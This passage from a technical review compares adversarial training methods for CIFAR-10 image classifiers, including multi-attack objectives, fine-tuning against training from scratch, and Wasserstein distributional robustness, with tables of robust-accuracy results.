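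On CIFAR-10, with an l∞ budget of 4/255, a network trained only against l∞ attacks reached 71.0% accuracy against them, and one trained only against l1 attacks reached 66.2%. A single network that matched both could score at most 66.2% when it had to classify each image correctly under both attacks. MAX reached 61.1% and AVG 59.4%. Both networks had 100% accuracy on the training images, so the shortfall appeared only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they couldn't learn features that resisted both attacks. If adding a second attack generally makes overfitting worse, training with a combined objective would need the extra images even more than TRADES does.

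Pointwise and W2 attackers should conflict less than l∞ and l1 attackers, because they differ only in how they divide the budget among images.

#### From scratch or by fine-tuning?

Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, directly compared training from scratch with fine-tuning. They first trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, against l∞ attacks at 8/255. Its accuracy was 48.1% against those attacks but only 7.7% against the union of l∞, l2 and l1 attacks. They then fine-tuned it for three epochs with each of five methods, and trained new networks for 80 epochs with the same methods.

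Besides MAX and AVG, Croce and Hein tested MSD, which comes from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). At every step of the attack, MSD tries one move for each distance and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The three moves share a gradient, so MSD takes about twice as long as ordinary adversarial training, while MAX and AVG take about three times as long. SAT picks one of the three attacks at random for each batch. Croce and Hein's own method, E-AT, picks either an l1 or an l∞ attack for each batch, favoring the one that currently causes more errors. SAT and E-AT take about as long as training against one attack.

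| Method | l∞ accuracy, fine-tuned | l∞ accuracy, from scratch | Union accuracy, fine-tuned | Union accuracy, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 45.2% | 45.7% | 42.2% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 44.9% | 44.9% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 44.3% | 43.0% | 42.2% | 42.4% |
| SAT | 43.5% | 40.7% | 41.0% | 40.4% |
| AVG | 43.3% | 40.8% | 40.6% | 40.1% |

Training from scratch didn't give more l∞ robustness than fine-tuning. MAX did half a point better from scratch, which is within the variation between runs, MSD scored the same, and the other three methods did worse. All five methods, trained either way, fell below the original network's 48.1%. Training from scratch raised the union robustness of MAX by 1.8 points and MSD by 1.3, but it took far longer. At 466 seconds per epoch, training MAX from scratch for 80 epochs takes over ten hours, while fine-tuning for three epochs takes 23 minutes.

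With a larger network, a 28-layer WideResNet, Croce and Hein again found that training from scratch against several attacks lowered l∞ accuracy. That accuracy was 52.0% with l∞ training alone, 48.4% with MAX and 45.4% with AVG.

The gap between MAX and AVG suggests a weakness in the combined objective. Croce and Hein found that MAX selected the l∞ attack most often, l1 three to four times less often, and l2 hardly ever. MAX thus concentrated on the hardest attack, while AVG weighted all three equally and lost more l∞ accuracy. With fixed β and γ, the combined objective couldn't adjust its weighting in this way.

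A version of MAX might suit it better. Bai and colleagues could run both attacks and train on whichever altered copy of each image had the higher loss. If longer moves always raise the loss, the images with steepness 1, 1, 3 and 5 in the earlier example would move by 8, 8, 8 and 13.3. Every image would move at least as far as in the pointwise attack, and the steepest would keep its longer W2 move. The root-mean-square change would be 9.6, somewhat above the W2 budget of 8. Applying MAX to the two overall penalties would add nothing to W2 training, because the exact W2 penalty is always at least as large as the pointwise one.

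#### Networks trained with extra images

Croce and Hein also applied E-AT for three epochs to larger networks. Other teams had trained three of these networks with 500,000 extra real photographs. For those three, half of every batch came from the extra photographs. The figures are l∞ accuracy on 1,000 test images.

| Network | Extra photographs | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | no | 50.9% | 46.0% | −4.9 |
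| Gowal and colleagues, 34 layers | no | 56.6% | 49.3% | −7.3 |
| Carmon and colleagues, 28 layers | yes | 59.1% | 52.6% | −6.5 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 28 layers | yes | 62.9% | 53.9% | −9.0 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 70 layers | yes | 65.6% | 54.3% | −11.3 |

The fourth row is almost certainly the Gowal network that Bai and colleagues fine-tuned. It lost 3.05 points in their experiment and 9.0 in this one, even though the batches here still contained extra photographs. Keeping the extra data doesn't prevent a loss when the new attack conflicts strongly with the old one, as l1 does with l∞. Croce and Hein didn't repeat the runs without the extra photographs, so their results don't show how much the photographs helped. Networks that started out more robust also tended to lose more, which fits the idea that Bai and colleagues' more robust networks had more robustness to lose.

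The 70-layer network's accuracy on the union rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, the best result reported at the time. Croce and Hein didn't train a network of that size from scratch for comparison. One epoch with extra data took more than 10,000 seconds on a V100 graphics processor, so 400 epochs would have taken over six weeks.

Experiments of this kind also need careful evaluation. MSD's CIFAR-10 network had a reported accuracy of 47.0% on the union, which Croce and Hein's stronger attacks cut to 41.4%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained against three gradient-based attacks had partly learned to hide their gradients, and attacks that need no gradient reduced accuracy to about 50%. Good results from a combined objective would need to be confirmed with Le and colleagues' stronger W2 attack.

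On the wider problem, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that training against several threats has brought only limited gains, and that redesigned losses such as TRADES improve only marginally on standard adversarial training.

### Distributional training from scratch

Several teams have trained networks from scratch with objectives they call distributional. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the Wasserstein budget with a price λ on movement:

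$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{L(f_\theta(x'),y)-\lambda\,d(x',x)^2\big\}\Big]$$

The attacker moves an image for as long as the loss rises faster than the penalty. If the loss rises in a straight line with steepness g, moving the image by m adds gm to the loss and λm² to the penalty, so the best move is m = g/(2λ). For the four images with steepness 1, 1, 3 and 5, setting λ = 3/16 gives moves of 2.7, 2.7, 8 and 13.3, the same moves the W2 attacker chose with a budget of 8. The attacker can calculate each image's move separately, without knowing Υ.

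However, a fixed penalty doesn't fix the budget. If training halves the steepness of the loss at every image, the same penalty produces moves half as long, and the effective budget drops from 8 to 4. Bai and colleagues rejected a fixed penalty because it isn't guaranteed to be close to right for a chosen budget. Sinha and colleagues accepted this limitation in return for mathematical guarantees, which hold for smooth losses and small to moderate amounts of robustness. Their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training.

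Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, use "distributional" in a different sense, for an attacker that learns a probability distribution over many possible changes to each image. A bonus for variety stops the attacker from settling on a single worst change. Every change still has to stay within the l∞ budget, so the attacker can't move budget from one image to another. The method addresses overfitting to one attack algorithm and has little bearing on W2 robustness.

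#### A limit that gives way slightly

Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, came closest to a combined objective. They softened the pointwise limit so that an attacked image can go past it, but with a penalty that climbs steeply. They also adjusted the weight on this penalty after every batch, raising it when the average penalty exceeded a target and lowering it when the average fell short. This keeps the average near the target without estimating Υ, and might reduce the compute needed to train against a W2 attacker on 20 million images.

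They trained 34-layer WideResNets from scratch on CIFAR-10 without extra data and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Replacing the pointwise version of each loss with the distributional one raised robust accuracy from 52.12% to 52.98% for standard adversarial training, from 53.82% to 54.45% for TRADES, and from 53.91% to 54.40% for a method that perturbs the weights as well as the images. The gains are small but consistent across the three methods. Enlarging the pointwise budget by about 10% or 20% gave much smaller average gains or none, so the flexible limit itself seems to matter.

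Bui and colleagues also attacked smaller networks with larger perturbation budgets. The distributional version of TRADES raised accuracy under PGD from 51.9% to 53.6% at 8/255, from 18.9% to 20.7% at 16/255, and from 9.1% to 10.9% at 20/255. It also raised clean accuracy from 80.8% to 84.4%. More images therefore seem to lie far from the decision boundary, which would make a W2 attack harder. This suggests that training from scratch can improve pointwise and W2 robustness together, at least without extra data.

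However, the attacker Bui and colleagues used was much closer to a pointwise attacker than to W-PGD. By the end of training, 77.9% of the pixel changes exceeded the limit, but none by more than 10%. W-PGD can move a steep image much further. Bui and colleagues also never tested their networks with a W2 attack. They tried the method of Sinha and colleagues, but it performed poorly in their experiments.

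This gap in testing was common. Bai and colleagues noted in 2023 that even papers that used distributional threats to justify their training methods had tested them with ordinary pointwise attacks. A newer theoretical paper, *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026), bounds the difference between the lowest worst-case loss achievable on a training sample and the lowest achievable on the true distribution. The bounds cover soft limits like that of Bui and colleagues, but the paper doesn't test networks trained against W2 and pointwise attackers together.

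### Could fine-tuning do the same?

Training from scratch on a large mixed dataset would keep the generated images in the batches, and the combined objective would keep a pointwise penalty in the loss. Either change could be made without the other, and neither requires starting from random weights.

The generated images probably matter more for the networks trained with them. Wang and colleagues reached only 54.37% under AutoAttack when they trained on the original photographs alone with TRADES, which targets only pointwise attacks. A network trained on the same photographs with a combined objective would also have to resist W2 attacks, so it would probably do no better. After fine-tuning at its best setting, the Wang network was probably still about ten points more robust than that. Training from scratch without generated images would therefore lose far more pointwise robustness than fine-tuning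 did.

The pointwise penalty would help most if the W2 attacker or its loss function caused the decline, but it might not be enough on its own. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how further training against various attacks affected a CIFAR-10 network that already resisted l∞ attacks. More training against pixel attacks lowered robustness to those same attacks, possibly because the initial weights were a poor starting point. Applying the penalty to generated images as well as photographs would provide more training signal, since a network like Wang's has trained on each of its 20 million generated images only a few times, and a developer can generate new ones.

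Adding both changes to fine-tuning would increase the number of passes per update from about 31 to 52. A 20-epoch run would take less than twice as long, which is short enough that a developer could try many values of β and γ.

Training from scratch would avoid resetting the last layer or adding noise to the weights, but fine-tuning doesn't require either step. Croce and Hein fine-tuned whole networks with a learning rate that started at 0.01 or 0.05 and fell tenfold after each epoch. Training from scratch would also let the network develop all its features under both attackers, but new features may not be necessary. When Bai and colleagues froze the Cui network's features and retrained only its last layer, W2 accuracy rose by 4.86 points under W-PGD. If that gain survives a stronger attack, features learned against a pointwise attacker can support considerably more W2 robustness than the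 network had with its original last layer.
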